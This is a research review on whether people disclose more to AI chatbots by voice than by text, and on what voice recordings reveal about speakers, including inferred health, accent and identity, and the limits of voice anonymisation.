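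In three studies, *Speaking in Private* found that people expected more privacy for information they disclosed by speech than by text. This expectation could lead people to talk more freely if they believe a company will meet it, or to say less if they doubt that it will.

**Speakers have less time to edit** than people who type, so speech should contain more slips and fewer polished claims. This fits the health experiment, where people gave fewer flattering answers by voice. It doesn't fit the iPhone experiment, unless the extra time to answer by text helped people remember more than it helped them hide. Editing can't explain the Cleverbot result, because people mostly asked questions from a list and had little of their own to edit.

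*Examining Input Modalities and Visual Feedback Designs in Mobile Expressive Writing* summarises earlier research which found that speaking to a mobile device takes less effort than typing. People should therefore disclose more in total when they speak in an open conversation, though not necessarily more per word. The difference in effort should hardly matter in a survey that accepts only "yes" or "no".

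In one experiment, students who evaluated a course by speaking to a conversational agent gave less information than those who typed, but the information was of higher quality. Speech may have the greatest advantage on a phone, where typing is awkward, and when people have a long story to tell.

The risk of being overheard should reduce spoken disclosure only when other people are within earshot. The machine's voice can also reveal sensitive information, for instance through a spoken question about an infection. Headphones prevent that, but people nearby can still hear what the user says.

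Fear of being overheard is probably the easiest cause to test, but the main experiments provide little evidence about it. In audio-CASI, respondents listen through earphones and answer silently. Alexa's users were alone. Cleverbot's users were on a busy street, but they had only harmless questions to ask and chose what to share by ticking boxes. The high drop-out rate in the German survey could be due to fear of being overheard, trouble with the microphone, or dislike of recording oneself.

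### When each cause should matter most

Bonezzi and colleagues' framework fits these mixed results because it allows for some processes that increase disclosure and others that reduce it. The same person can therefore disclose more by voice in one situation and less in another. The table applies the framework to the causes above.

| Possible cause | Expected effect of speaking | Where it should matter most |
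|---|---|---|
| Weaker self-control | More complaints and easy agreement, but perhaps fewer confessions | Emotional conversations and requests for permission |
| Lower perceived anonymity | Less disclosure | Crimes and other secrets that people don't want linked to their name |
| Less time to edit | More slips and fewer polished claims | Flattering topics and long personal accounts |
| Less effort per word | More in total, with no clear change per word | Open conversations, especially on a phone |
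| Being overheard | Less disclosure | Shared homes, offices and public transport |

Someone alone in a parked car may tell a voiced AI more about their failing marriage than they would type, because talking is easy and nobody else can hear. On a crowded train, they would probably type or wait. Even in the car, the same person might be more willing to admit to tax fraud in text, since a recording of their voice would be harder to disown than a typed message.

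The size of these effects is still unknown, and several causes usually operate together. Researchers could separate them by changing one at a time. To test editing, they could let some speakers correct a transcript before sending it. To test anonymity, they could tell some speakers that software will disguise their voice before anyone can hear it. To test the fear of being overheard, they could have some people speak in a closed room and others with a stranger nearby. If speakers in the closed room disclosed as much as typists, but those near a stranger disclosed less, a private place to talk would increase candour more than a better synthetic voice would.

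## Open conversation with voiced language models

In an open conversation, the questions aren't set beforehand. A user can mention a divorce or keep quiet about it, and a language model can ask more, offer sympathy or move on. Fixed questionnaires can't show how voice affects these choices. The most direct evidence comes from the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, in which people who typed to ChatGPT scored higher on self-disclosure than people who spoke to it. But those who spoke spent more time with it, so they may have revealed just as much in total.

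### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues gave adults across the United States ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text, a "neutral" voice or an "engaging" voice. They also assigned the kind of topic. Some people talked about whatever they liked, while others got a daily prompt that was either personal, such as "Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life", or impersonal, such as a request for ideas to reduce household waste. This made nine groups, with an average of 109 people in each among the 981 who finished.

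The researchers asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, with no upper limit. They registered their main questions in advance, and these concerned loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The analysis of self-disclosure was exploratory. They also compared emotional cues, topics and 18 kinds of chatbot behaviour, and with so many comparisons some differences will appear by chance.

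GPT-4o scored every message for information, thoughts and feelings, using a scheme adapted from Azy Barak and Orit Gluck-Ofri's 2007 scheme for online forum posts. A wish to go to medical school scores 2 out of 3 for thoughts, while self-hatred after lashing out at a friend scores 3. Annoyance about parking scores 2 for feelings, and terror of failing an exam scores 3. A scheme designed for written posts may suit typed messages better than speech transcripts, which are more fragmented.

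Text users had the highest disclosure scores. People disclosed more to the engaging voice than to the neutral one, sharing more information and thoughts but about the same level of feelings. A separate word count gave a similar result. People who talked to the engaging voice used more reflective words and more words such as "I" and "my", but those who talked to the neutral voice used emotional words at least as often.

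In text conversations, users and the chatbot had similar disclosure scores, while in voice conversations users scored lower than the chatbot. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that users and the chatbot mirrored each other more in text. A chatbot has no private life to reveal, so its score reflects remarks that only sound personal. Such remarks could encourage users to share personal things in return, but the trial can't show whether they did because it didn't vary them separately.

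### Why typed messages may score higher

The scores are averages per message, and people tend to put more into one typed message than into one spoken turn. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed the same trial in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, and their results show that the choice of unit can affect how the modes compare. They used a language model to look for emotional cues, such as a user sharing a personal problem or seeking support. Fang and colleagues calculated the share of messages that contained these cues and found that it was highest overall among text users. Phang and colleagues instead counted conversations with at least one message containing a given cue, and found "a more mixed picture" across the three modes.

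The two analyses suggest that text's lead depends partly on the unit counted, although they measure emotional cues rather than self-disclosure. Counting whole conversations also introduces a bias, because longer conversations have more chances of a false alarm. If the model wrongly flags 2% of messages, a conversation with five user messages has about a 10% chance of containing a false alarm, and one with 15 has a 26% chance. If spoken conversations contain more and shorter messages, this method makes voice users look more emotional than they are.

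Phang and colleagues propose a correction for conversation length. For a conversation with *N* messages, *m* of which the model flagged, the corrected score is the chance that a fixed number *K* of messages drawn at random includes at least one flagged message. This is 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If *K* is five, a conversation of 15 messages with one flagged would score one third instead of counting in full. They illustrate the correction by comparing heavy and light users, and the overall pattern changed little. The correction would also be useful for comparing voice with text.

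The chatbots also behaved differently, and only the two voice chatbots had special instructions about their personality. A language model classified 47% of the text chatbot's messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. The text chatbot also acknowledged users' feelings most often, in 15% of its messages, compared with 11% for the engaging voice and 9% for the neutral one.

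People may have disclosed more in text because the chatbot was more sympathetic, or the chatbot may have been more sympathetic because they disclosed more. Comparing the two voice groups is cleaner because only the chatbot's instructions differed. People disclosed more to the voice with the warmer instructions, so the chatbot's manner probably affects disclosure. Manner could therefore also explain some of the gap between text and voice. Testing this would require a text chatbot with the same instructions as each voice.

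Interruptions are another possible cause. The model that judged the chatbots' behaviour classified 14% of the engaging voice's messages as ignoring the user's discomfort or need for space, compared with 3% in text. Fang and colleagues suggest that the voice sometimes cut people off before they had put their thoughts into words. If so, the trial may understate what people would tell a full-duplex system such as GPT‑Live.

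Text users also asked more often for help drafting and editing documents. Someone who pastes in a job application reveals their age, employer and career history. This counts as self-disclosure, but it is weak evidence of whether people confide more readily when they type. Comparing voice and text only in the group with personal prompts would reduce this problem, since everyone there had a similar task.

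### How longer conversations could make up the difference

Text users spent an estimated 4.35 minutes a day with the chatbot, neutral-voice users 5.56, and engaging-voice users 6.16. Neutral-voice users would therefore have disclosed as much in total as text users if they disclosed at 78% of the text users' rate per minute (4.35/5.56). For engaging-voice users, the figure is 71% (4.35/6.16).

If disclosure per minute were 22% lower with the neutral voice than in text, or 29% lower with the engaging voice, total disclosure would be the same as in text. These break-even points are hypothetical because the trial did not report disclosure per minute. The table shows what total disclosure would be at different rates.

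| Assumed disclosure per minute in voice | Total with neutral voice, compared with text | Total with engaging voice, compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| Same as text | 28% more | 42% more |
| 15% lower | 9% more | 20% more |
| 22% lower | About the same | 10% more |
| 29% lower | 9% less | About the same |
| 40% lower | 23% less | 15% less |

The scores per message can't tell us which row is right, because speakers may spread what they say over more messages.

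The minutes of use are also uncertain. According to Phang and colleagues, the researchers estimated them from the times of the messages. They counted the whole gap between messages if it was a minute or less, but only 15 seconds if it was longer. A text user who spent 90 seconds writing about a miscarriage would therefore add only 15 seconds to the total. A speaker is more likely to tell the same story over several short turns, so more of that time would count.

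The text group's average suggests that the method underestimated their time. The button for moving on from the daily task appeared only after five minutes, yet the estimate for text was 4.35 minutes. Missed days could explain some of the shortfall, but uncounted typing time probably does too. If text users spent five minutes a day and the voice figures were right, the break-even points would fall to 10% and 19%. However, the method also tends to underestimate time in voice, so the size of the error is unknown.

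Multiplying average talking time by average disclosure rate can also give the wrong total if the people who talk longest disclose at a different rate from everyone else. If one voice user talks for two minutes and reveals one detail per minute, and another talks for ten minutes and reveals three per minute, the averages are six minutes and two details per minute, which suggests 12 details per person. The two users actually reveal 2 and 30 details, an average of 16. To compare total disclosure, researchers would need to calculate each person's total before averaging.

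Voice may add more time, and more total disclosure, outside the trial than the averages suggest. Most participants used the chatbot little more than the minimum, but the heaviest user averaged almost 28 minutes a day, and heavy users showed more emotional cues. Among the tenth of participants who used the chatbot most, the largest group had the engaging voice and could talk about anything they liked. Commercial products resemble that condition more than the ones with a daily assignment.

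### How much more people say aloud

Voice can also increase how much people say without making conversations longer. In Wuttke and colleagues' experiment with German interviews about migration policy, the median session lasted 9.6 minutes by voice and 9.9 by chat, but people produced an average of 52.5 words per minute by voice and 21.1 by chat. These rates cover the whole session, including time spent listening or reading.

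At those rates, people in the MIT and OpenAI trial would have typed about 92 words a day, or spoken about 292 to the neutral voice and 323 to the engaging one. They could then disclose about 70% less per word in voice than in text and still disclose as much in total. This is only a rough illustration because it combines different people, languages and tasks.

However, much of the extra speech may be repetition or elaboration. *Voice-Based AI Feedback in Higher Education* (Tamme, Schilling and Hantel, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Lenzner and colleagues in which people either spoke or wrote their answers to follow-up questions. The spoken answers had about three times as many words but only 0.3 more themes. If disclosures increase as slowly as themes, a speaker who says three times as much reveals only slightly more. But extra detail can be sensitive even when it adds no new theme. A five-minute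 account of an illness has the same theme as "I was ill last year", but it could identify the diagnosis, the hospital and the doctor.

Voice may have a greater advantage in long conversations. In the migration interviews, typed answers got shorter after about the tenth exchange, while spoken answers shortened much less. People often leave the most personal things until late in a conversation, after they have decided whether to trust the listener, and someone who is typing may be too tired by then to mention them.

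When Wuttke and colleagues asked people which format they would want next time, many chose an ordinary questionnaire over an AI interview, especially those who had typed. People who had chosen voice themselves were the exception. Those who enjoy talking to a machine will probably do it more often, so they could disclose more in total even if voice doesn't change what they say in any one conversation.

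The voice interviews used OpenAI's GPT Realtime, a speech-to-speech model from August 2025, and let the interviewer and participant interrupt each other. In an early test, some people said the interviewer interrupted while they were still thinking. The researchers changed its settings, and most people then found the timing reasonable. Interruptions therefore depend partly on settings, so people could disclose different amounts to two products built on the same voice model.

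The interviews were about a political issue, and Wuttke and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the method would produce equally rich answers on highly sensitive topics. For example, people who talk at length about housing shortages may still say very little about their own debts.

Course evaluations would be a useful test, because students may hesitate to criticise someone who grades them. Tamme and colleagues plan to have an AI interview about 60 students by phone at MIT's business school. They expect students to speak candidly because the AI will seem attentive but not judgmental. In a pilot at the Technical University of Munich, the phone system worked and the comments seemed richer than typical written ones, but the researchers had not yet formally analysed them.

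The planned study has no text group. The researchers intend to compare the spoken feedback with published results from written course surveys, which usually have no follow-up questions. Their AI will ask for an example or an explanation when an answer is short. If students say more, the follow-up questions could be the reason, and a text chatbot that asked the same questions might get just as much feedback.

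### Whether voice changes the subject

Voice could affect disclosure by leading people to talk about different things, even if they are equally candid about each subject. In *Future You*, Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 92 people talk to an AI for about seven minutes. Most talked to a simulated older version of themselves, presented as a text chatbot, a voice or an animated face that spoke. The rest talked to a neutral voice for comparison.

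Career concerns made up 52.6% of the themes in text conversations. Voice and the animated face led to more reflection on existential questions, which made up 31.1% and 26.0% of themes, respectively. With only about 23 people per version, a few unusually reflective participants could have shifted these shares considerably.

Reflection of this kind is deep but rarely sensitive. Career plans can be sensitive without being deep, since someone who admits to secretly looking for another job could get into trouble with their employer. The AI also already had a lot of information about each participant's life, because participants had answered questions about themselves to create their future self. Repeating those facts to the same system would not count as self-disclosure.

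In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people with the engaging voice made more small talk and asked fewer factual questions than either of the other groups. People with the neutral voice more often sought advice or explanations. The personality of the voice also influenced what people discussed, so "voice" is too broad a category to predict the subject. The trial doesn't suggest that voice reliably makes conversations deeper.

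For comparison, *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey* (Oates, Crichton and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with human interviewers that predates current chatbots. In 2019, the researchers conducted 154 online interviews, randomly assigning people to video, audio, one of two kinds of chat, email or one of two kinds of written survey. The questions became increasingly sensitive, and included ones about people's biggest disappointment, most common sexual fantasy and greatest source of guilt. The interviewers could ask follow-up questions in every format except the surveys.

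Assistants who did not know the study's purpose sorted the answers into themes, and the number of themes measured the breadth of what people revealed. The researchers noticed some differences between formats in rapport, disclosure and anonymity, but found little evidence that the format affected the interview data overall. People may therefore reveal similar material whether they talk or type, as long as the same kind of listener asks the same personal questions.

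However, with only 18 audio interviews and 23 ordinary chats, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between the two groups of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Researchers found much smaller differences between spoken and texted questionnaires.

The experiment may also have missed an effect because of who took part. Participants had to be willing to use every format, agree to be recorded and have a quiet, private place to talk. Only 27% of the 1,240 applicants qualified, and the most common reason for exclusion was unwillingness to be recorded or to use one of the formats, usually video or audio. The experiment therefore excluded many of the people who would have been most guarded in a spoken interview. Its results apply best to people who are comfortable with voice and alone at home.

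### What people tell ChatGPT in everyday use

Phang and colleagues searched for emotional cues in 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from ordinary use in October and November 2024. Most cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. The researchers think that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. In the trial, where participants could not choose the mode, voice users did not clearly show more emotional cues than text users.

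The gap in the logs also depends on what else people do in each mode. For example, someone might have two emotional conversations a week in each mode, plus 38 practical ones by text and three by voice. Emotional conversations would then make up 5% of their text conversations and 40% of their voice conversations, even though they confide equally often in both.

This concentration matters for privacy even if voice doesn't cause it. Voice conversations in these logs were more likely to be emotional than text conversations, so a leak of voice conversations could expose more emotional material than a leak of the same number of text conversations. A law or company policy aimed at voice would therefore cover a disproportionate share of emotional conversations. It would not necessarily lead people to confide less, because they could have the same conversations by text.

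In these logs, conversations in the older Standard Voice Mode, a chain of separate models, contained slightly more emotional cues than those in the more lifelike Advanced Voice Mode. Phang and colleagues suggest that users may not yet have got used to the newer mode, which had only recently come out. The people who chose each mode may also have differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the sound.

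Averages hide large differences between users. In a separate analysis of about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, most people rarely or never showed most of the cues, but a small number showed some of them in more than half of their conversations. An experiment with 100 people might include only a few such users, although they could account for much of the sensitive information that a voice service collects.

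Logs that users donate to researchers better show how common personal disclosure is. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people in the United States and four European countries. The participants had requested their data from OpenAI using their right under European data protection law. Most of the conversations took place before the researchers asked for them, so people had no reason to behave differently for the study.

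GPT-4o found personal data in 35% of the conversations and 22% of the turns (a turn is one user message and its reply). Common kinds included locations, family and friends, health, business projects, and personal views and feelings. Personal data is a broader category than sensitive information, since it includes details such as the name of someone's home town, which is unlikely to embarrass them.

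GPT-4o's labels for personal data agreed with human labels 79% of the time in a check of 50 conversations. Errors in both directions may partly cancel out, but the 22% figure could still be several points too high or too low. The participants were also regular users, with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so the figures may not apply to occasional users.

### Mode compared with topic, role and memory

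Karnam and colleagues also sorted turns in the logs by whether the user treated ChatGPT as an advisor, an assistant or a companion. Companion turns, which included social and emotional conversation, made up 35.2% of audio turns and 13.7% of turns in other formats. They suggest that speaking makes it easier to treat ChatGPT as a social partner. But the difference may also arise because people who want a companion choose voice, as Phang and colleagues suspect.

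These percentages also imply that audio accounted for only about 2% to 3% of turns, since companion turns made up 14.2% of all turns, just half a percentage point more than in the non-audio formats. A few people who regularly talked to ChatGPT as a friend could therefore have strongly influenced the audio figure.

A calculation with invented disclosure rates shows how much the difference in roles could matter. If people revealed personal data in 35% of companion turns and 19% of other turns, whether they spoke or typed, the overall rate would be 24.6% in audio and 21.2% in other formats. Audio would seem to increase disclosure by more than three percentage points, even though it had no effect within either role. A comparison of voice and text logs should therefore account for role.

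Apparent disclosures in companion conversations are difficult to interpret, though, because roleplay accounted for 43.3% of those conversations. Mental health accounted for 24.3%. A user who describes a violent childhood while playing a character may be revealing nothing about themselves. A program that processes only one message at a time could easily attribute the character's history to the user.

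Topic has a more predictable effect than mode. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, both the users and the chatbot showed more emotional cues in the groups with personal prompts than in the others, which was the purpose of the prompts. The effect of mode was less consistent. Someone who types about a bereavement will almost certainly reveal more than someone who discusses recycling aloud. Voice could therefore matter more if it leads people to more personal topics than if it makes them slightly franker about the same topic.

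In the donated logs, people disclosed personal data more often over time, disclosed more kinds of it, and discussed a wider range of topics. Health conversations made up a larger share with GPT-4o than with the earlier GPT-3.5. The audio features that arrived with GPT-4o may have contributed, but too few turns were in audio for voice to explain much of the overall change. Better answers and greater familiarity are more likely reasons.

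Memory also complicates the comparison. The trial left ChatGPT's memory on for both text and voice, so having it on can't explain the difference between the groups. But Phang and colleagues did not compare people with and without memory. They write that in a future trial they would consider either requiring or forbidding personalisation of the chatbot.

Memory may make people warier, but it could also lead them to disclose more by letting the chatbot ask how a hospital appointment went. It also complicates measurement, because a user who mentions the same illness every day tells a chatbot with memory something new only the first time, while a program that scores each message separately counts the illness every day. If speakers repeat themselves more than typists, counting messages could overstate how much new information speakers reveal. Researchers could avoid this by counting each distinct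 fact once per person, then comparing voice and text with memory switched on for half the users in each group.

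## What a recording reveals beyond the words

Most of the evidence on open conversation comes from transcripts, which leave out nonverbal disclosure, meaning what a recording reveals apart from the words. How much a company could learn from nonverbal disclosure depends on what software can infer from everyday recordings, but many published tests use recordings that are much easier to analyze.

### From sound wave to prediction

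A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a series of numbers, often 16,000 per second for speech. Software cuts the series into short, overlapping windows and analyses each one. A recording of *T* numbers, cut into windows of *N* numbers that start every *H* numbers, gives (*T* − *N*)/*H* + 1 windows, with the fraction rounded down. At that rate, ten seconds of speech contain 160,000 numbers, which make 998 windows if each is 400 numbers long (25 milliseconds) and a new one starts every 160 numbers (10 milliseconds).

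Older systems calculate features that engineers have chosen, such as pitch, loudness, the timing of pauses and the spectrum (how the sound's energy is spread across low and high frequencies). One standard set has 88 features and another has 6,373. In newer systems, a neural network trained on large amounts of speech produces its own numerical description of the sound, called a learned representation. In both cases, a classifier then learns from labelled recordings which patterns go with labels such as "depressed" or "not depressed".

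*Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* links depression to speech patterns such as lower pitch, a narrower pitch range, slower speech and less speech overall. But people may also speak slowly and flatly because they are tired or bored, so no single feature is conclusive.

An audio language model converts sound into the same kind of numerical form that it uses for text, combines this with a written question, and predicts the answer word by word. It therefore doesn't need a separate classifier for each trait, and anyone with a recording can ask it how old the speaker is without training anything.

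### Recognising a speaker

Speaker verification software judges whether two recordings come from the same person. Researchers usually report its equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where the software wrongly matches different people as often as it fails to match the same person. On a standard test of celebrity interviews, one recent system's rate was 0.14%. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested 18 public systems under 11 kinds of condition, including distance, noise and overlapping speech, and the best system's equal error rate averaged 9.96%.

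Even the strongest systems had error rates of about 26% when the two recordings contained different kinds of content, and 20% or more on tests of accents and dialects. With three seconds of speech instead of half a second, the average error across all 18 systems fell from 31.2% to 4.7% on one set of recordings, but only from 36.1% to 15.6% on another. A long conversation held close to a phone is therefore much easier to match than a short command shouted across a kitchen.

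Finding one voice among many is harder than comparing two. If software with a false-match rate of 0.14% compared a recording with a million stored voices, it would produce about 1,400 false matches. At a rate of 9.96%, it would produce almost 100,000. A company usually already knows who is logged in, so voice recognition would be more useful for finding out who else uses the account, or whether two accounts belong to the same person.

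General-purpose models can also recognise voices, though not reliably. *The Model Hears You* (2025) reports that GPT-4o identified speakers without relying on what they said. But *Cryfish* (2025) reports that another leading audio language model did little better than chance on noisy recordings made from a distance.

### Age, sex, accent and emotion

Some traits are much easier to infer from speech than others. In *Vox-Profile*, Feng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models on 3- to 15-second clips of English speech from more than 15 public datasets. Their best all-round model identified the speaker's sex correctly 98.0% of the time, but picked the correct age band, out of three broad ones, only 69.5% of the time. It identified the speaker's accent correctly 92.8% of the time when choosing among three broad groups and 75.8% of the time when choosing among 16 narrower ones.

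A person's accent doesn't reliably reveal their nationality, particularly if they speak several languages or their family has migrated. Feng and colleagues therefore avoided labelling accents by nationality.

Emotion is easier to recognise in acted speech than in natural speech. In *The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an audio language model was right 90.5% of the time on recordings of 24 speakers performing eight emotions. On natural speech from podcasts, the best model that Feng and colleagues tested had an F1 score of only about 0.42, averaged across emotions. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but a system that recognises acted anger may well miss a user's mild irritation.

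### Alcohol and illness

Researchers have tried for years to detect drunkenness from speech. The winner of a 2011 competition reached 73% from a single utterance, according to *Survey on biomarkers in human vocalizations* (2024). *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) describes a newer test that compares people's speech before drinking and about 30 minutes after a dose meant to bring them to the US driving limit. It treats speech as a rough sign of impairment, not proof of intoxication. The sober recording always comes first, so people's speech might also change because they are used to the task by the second recording.

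Claims about illness need particular care, because a model can appear to detect a disease when it has learned something else. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, trained depression detectors on interviews with 189 people, 56 of them depressed. One detector was 97.65% accurate when its training data included other clips of the people in the test, but only 58.74% accurate when it included none. The amount of training data and the test clips were the same both times, so the detector had apparently learned to recognise the people and recall their labels.

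Always answering "not depressed" would have been right for about 70% of the 189 people. If the test clips had a similar mix, the detector was less accurate on new speakers than that fixed answer. The most accurate version Yeh and colleagues tested on new speakers reached 70.31%.

The room or microphone can also skew a model's predictions. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, ran classifiers on the parts of recordings in which nobody was speaking. On depression interviews, a classifier with learned representations had an F1 score of 0.74 with either these near-silent parts or the full recordings. The classifier may therefore be detecting differences in how researchers recorded the two groups.

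Parkinson's disease can make speech quieter, slower and less clearly articulated, so there is good reason to expect that it can be detected in recordings of speech. Earlier studies reported accuracies of 81% to 89% on a Spanish dataset of 112 people. But with the largest set of hand-chosen features, Jouaiti and Ma's classifier scored almost the same on that dataset's silences (0.71) as on the full recordings (0.72). On a smaller dataset recorded by smartphone, scores were much higher on full recordings (0.87) than on silences (0.52), which suggests that the speech itself helped. However, that dataset had only 37 people, with about seven in the test group.

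In a much larger study, *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, Mazur, Costantino and Tom (2025) tested a commercial depression detector on free-form speech from over 14,000 adults in the United States and Canada. The tool identified 71% of people with moderate to severe depression, correctly ruled it out in 74% of those without it, and marked 20% of cases as uncertain. The tool's developer, Kintsugi, ran the study.

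Even on the same recordings, a detector's apparent accuracy depends on how researchers define depression. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* applied one model to pregnant participants and compared its scores with two questionnaires. It measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen depressed person higher than a randomly chosen person who isn't depressed, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.645 with a questionnaire that focuses on psychological symptoms, but 0.510 with one that also covers physical symptoms, which pregnancy itself can cause.

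### What a positive result means

Even a fairly accurate detector is usually wrong when it says that someone has an uncommon condition. Suppose that a detector correctly flags 80% of depressed people (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 80% of everyone else (its specificity). Among 1,000 users, 10% of them depressed, the results would be:

| | Flagged as depressed | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
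| Depressed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not depressed | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 people flagged, or about 31%, are depressed. The figure would be about 23% with the 71% sensitivity and 74% specificity that Mazur and colleagues reported.

A detector this inaccurate could still be useful to an advertiser. The people it flags have three times the average rate of depression, so targeting them could be profitable even though most of them aren't depressed. *How voice technology influences what we reveal about ourselves* (2022) describes industry patents for extracting information about consumers from audio, which show that companies are interested in such inferences but not that the methods work.

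People can't easily correct a wrong inference they don't know about. In slides published by the US Food and Drug Administration, Kintsugi described software that runs in the background of a medical call, "invisible to the patient", analysing speech and giving the clinician a signal. A clinician can respond to a false alarm by asking a few questions, but an insurer or employer might turn the person down without asking any. Kintsugi has since shut down its commercial operations and decided to release its core work as open source, which could let others use it in settings with no clinician.

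A voice can also affect a decision when nobody has asked for a diagnosis. *AudioTrust* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested audio language models with synthetic speech in scenarios about hiring, university admissions and loans. On average, the models' decisions scored 0.26 on a fairness scale where 1 means equal treatment of different groups. Accent and emotion could produce stronger biases than age or gender. A nervous applicant might therefore be turned down for a job because a model took hesitation for a lack of confidence. Feng and colleagues warn against using their trait classifiers to profile individuals or decide eligibility.

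### Background sound and bystanders

A recording can reveal where it was made as well as who is speaking. In one dataset of people who stutter, Jouaiti and Ma's classifier usually identified where each recording was made from the silent parts alone (F1 of 0.89). This is a flaw for medical research because it gives the classifier a shortcut. It also reduces speakers' privacy, since even their pauses can help identify where they are.

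Household sounds can reveal habits. In *The Man Behind the Sound*, a model scored 62.3% at matching domestic recordings to everyday activities, while random guessing scored 4.5%. The recordings covered only ten kinds of activity, and the score gave partial credit for similar answers. A real kitchen has many sounds at once, and a single recording of a blender doesn't show that someone uses it every morning.

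Background sound can also expose people who never chose to use the AI. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) lists background speakers and surrounding conversations among the privacy risks of these models. If a user asks for a recipe while their sister talks about a miscarriage on the phone nearby, the microphone may pick up the sister's voice and words, even though neither person chose to share them. A typed request would not include them.

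### What audio language models infer and refuse

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*, tested whether audio language models infer personal traits when asked. They gave 13 models 22,064 clips of real people, mostly from public lectures, and compared the answers with factual records. They also measured how an instruction not to infer personal attributes changed the refusal rates of six models. The table shows seven of the eight traits.

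| Trait | Highest accuracy of any model | Average refusal rate | Average refusal rate with privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 96% | 1% | 1% |
| Income | 61% | 28% | 100% |
| Education | 58% | 5% | 58% |
| Accent | 54% | 0% | 14% |
| Age | 50% | 1% | 32% |
| Health | 50% | 15% | 44% |
| Social class | 47% | 7% | 55% |

The instruction stopped nearly all answers about income but had no effect on answers about gender. Refusal rates also differed greatly between models. Without the instruction, GPT-4o Audio refused every question about weight and 94% of those about income, but only 26% of those about age. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused none about age.

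High accuracy doesn't always show that a model uses the voice. When the researchers gave the models empty audio, some weaker models' answers on social traits hardly changed. One of these models had the second-highest accuracy on income, at 52%, but it may have done well because its usual guess was common in the data.

Stronger models did appear to use the sound. Asking Qwen3-Omni-Flash to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 22 percentage points on accent and 11 on income, though similar instructions made some other models worse. When models received only transcripts, their accuracy was far lower. It fell below random guessing, perhaps because the models often replied that they couldn't tell, which would count as wrong.

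Public lecturers also talk more clearly than most people, often into good microphones, and their income and education may vary less. The results therefore can't show how accurately a model would judge the income of someone mumbling into a phone.

Li and colleagues also found few refusals. The 14 models they tested refused 9% of requests to infer private traits from the sound of a recording, and 12% when the instructions stressed privacy. Similar instructions raised refusals to repeat sensitive details spoken aloud, such as a bank account number, from 30% to 64%. Models apparently treat an account number as private more readily than age or ethnicity inferred from a voice.

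The newest models in these tests date from 2025, so current ones may refuse more often or infer more accurately. But refusals offer limited protection. A model that won't state someone's age may still change its advice because the person sounds old, and a company that holds the recording can analyse it with a different model.

### Removing traits from a voice

Voice anonymisation software changes a recording before the user shares it, so that the words seem to come from someone else. Most of it is designed to hide only the speaker's identity. In *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026), a competition for such systems, entrants had to conceal who was speaking but preserve the words and the emotion. The system in *EASY* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the same aim. Preserving emotion makes for a better conversation, but the listener can still tell when the user is upset.

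*Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) points out that software can infer traits from anonymised speech, and that a combination of traits may identify the speaker. Two sexes, three age bands and 16 accents, for example, give 96 combinations. If each were equally likely, about 60% of people in an office of 50 would have a combination that nobody else there shared. Real offices are less evenly mixed, and at the accuracy Feng and colleagues found, software would get all three traits right only about half the time if its errors were independent.

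Accent is a particular weakness of voice anonymisation. According to *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (2026), cues such as accent, rhythm and speaking style can still identify a speaker after anonymisation, especially when there are few possible speakers.

Converting speech to text and back removes more of a speaker's accent than converting the sound directly. Feng and colleagues compared two systems that make one speaker sound like another. When they tried to make British speakers sound North American, the system that worked directly on the sound left the British accent intact. A classifier's average score for a British accent was 55% before conversion and 60% afterwards. With the system that went through text, the score fell to 2%, although the result still didn't sound very North American.

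The safest way to hide the voice is to transcribe speech on the user's device and send only the text. This also removes background noise, as long as the software doesn't transcribe other people's conversations. But the AI then can't respond to tone of voice, and the company still receives the words.

### What text gives away

A voice user can reveal more than a text user while saying less. A spoken request for tomorrow's weather contains no sensitive words, but the recording may indicate the speaker's sex, approximate age and accent, and may include an argument in the next room. Someone who types three paragraphs about a work project may reveal none of this.

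However, a company can also infer sensitive traits from text. In *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 1,108 primary care visits, 253 of them by patients who scored as depressed on a questionnaire. They detected depression with an AUC of 0.675 from only the first 128 tokens of the patient's speech, or roughly 100 words. That is slightly higher than the voice model's best result in the pregnancy study, though the patients and questionnaires were different.

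Chen and colleagues were better able to detect depression from transcripts when they included the doctor's words, because doctors' language tended to mirror that of depressed patients. A chatbot's replies might similarly contain clues about the user, so deleting only the user's messages may not remove everything sensitive. But the transcripts came from spoken conversations with a doctor, and people may choose different words when they type to an AI.

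A voice user gives a company the sound of their voice as well as their words, so a spoken message should usually reveal at least as much as the same message typed. The sound adds most when the words are impersonal, as in a request for the weather, and much less when they are already explicit. The typed message "my antidepressants have stopped working" is far better evidence of depression than a positive result from a voice detector whose positive results are right 31% of the time.

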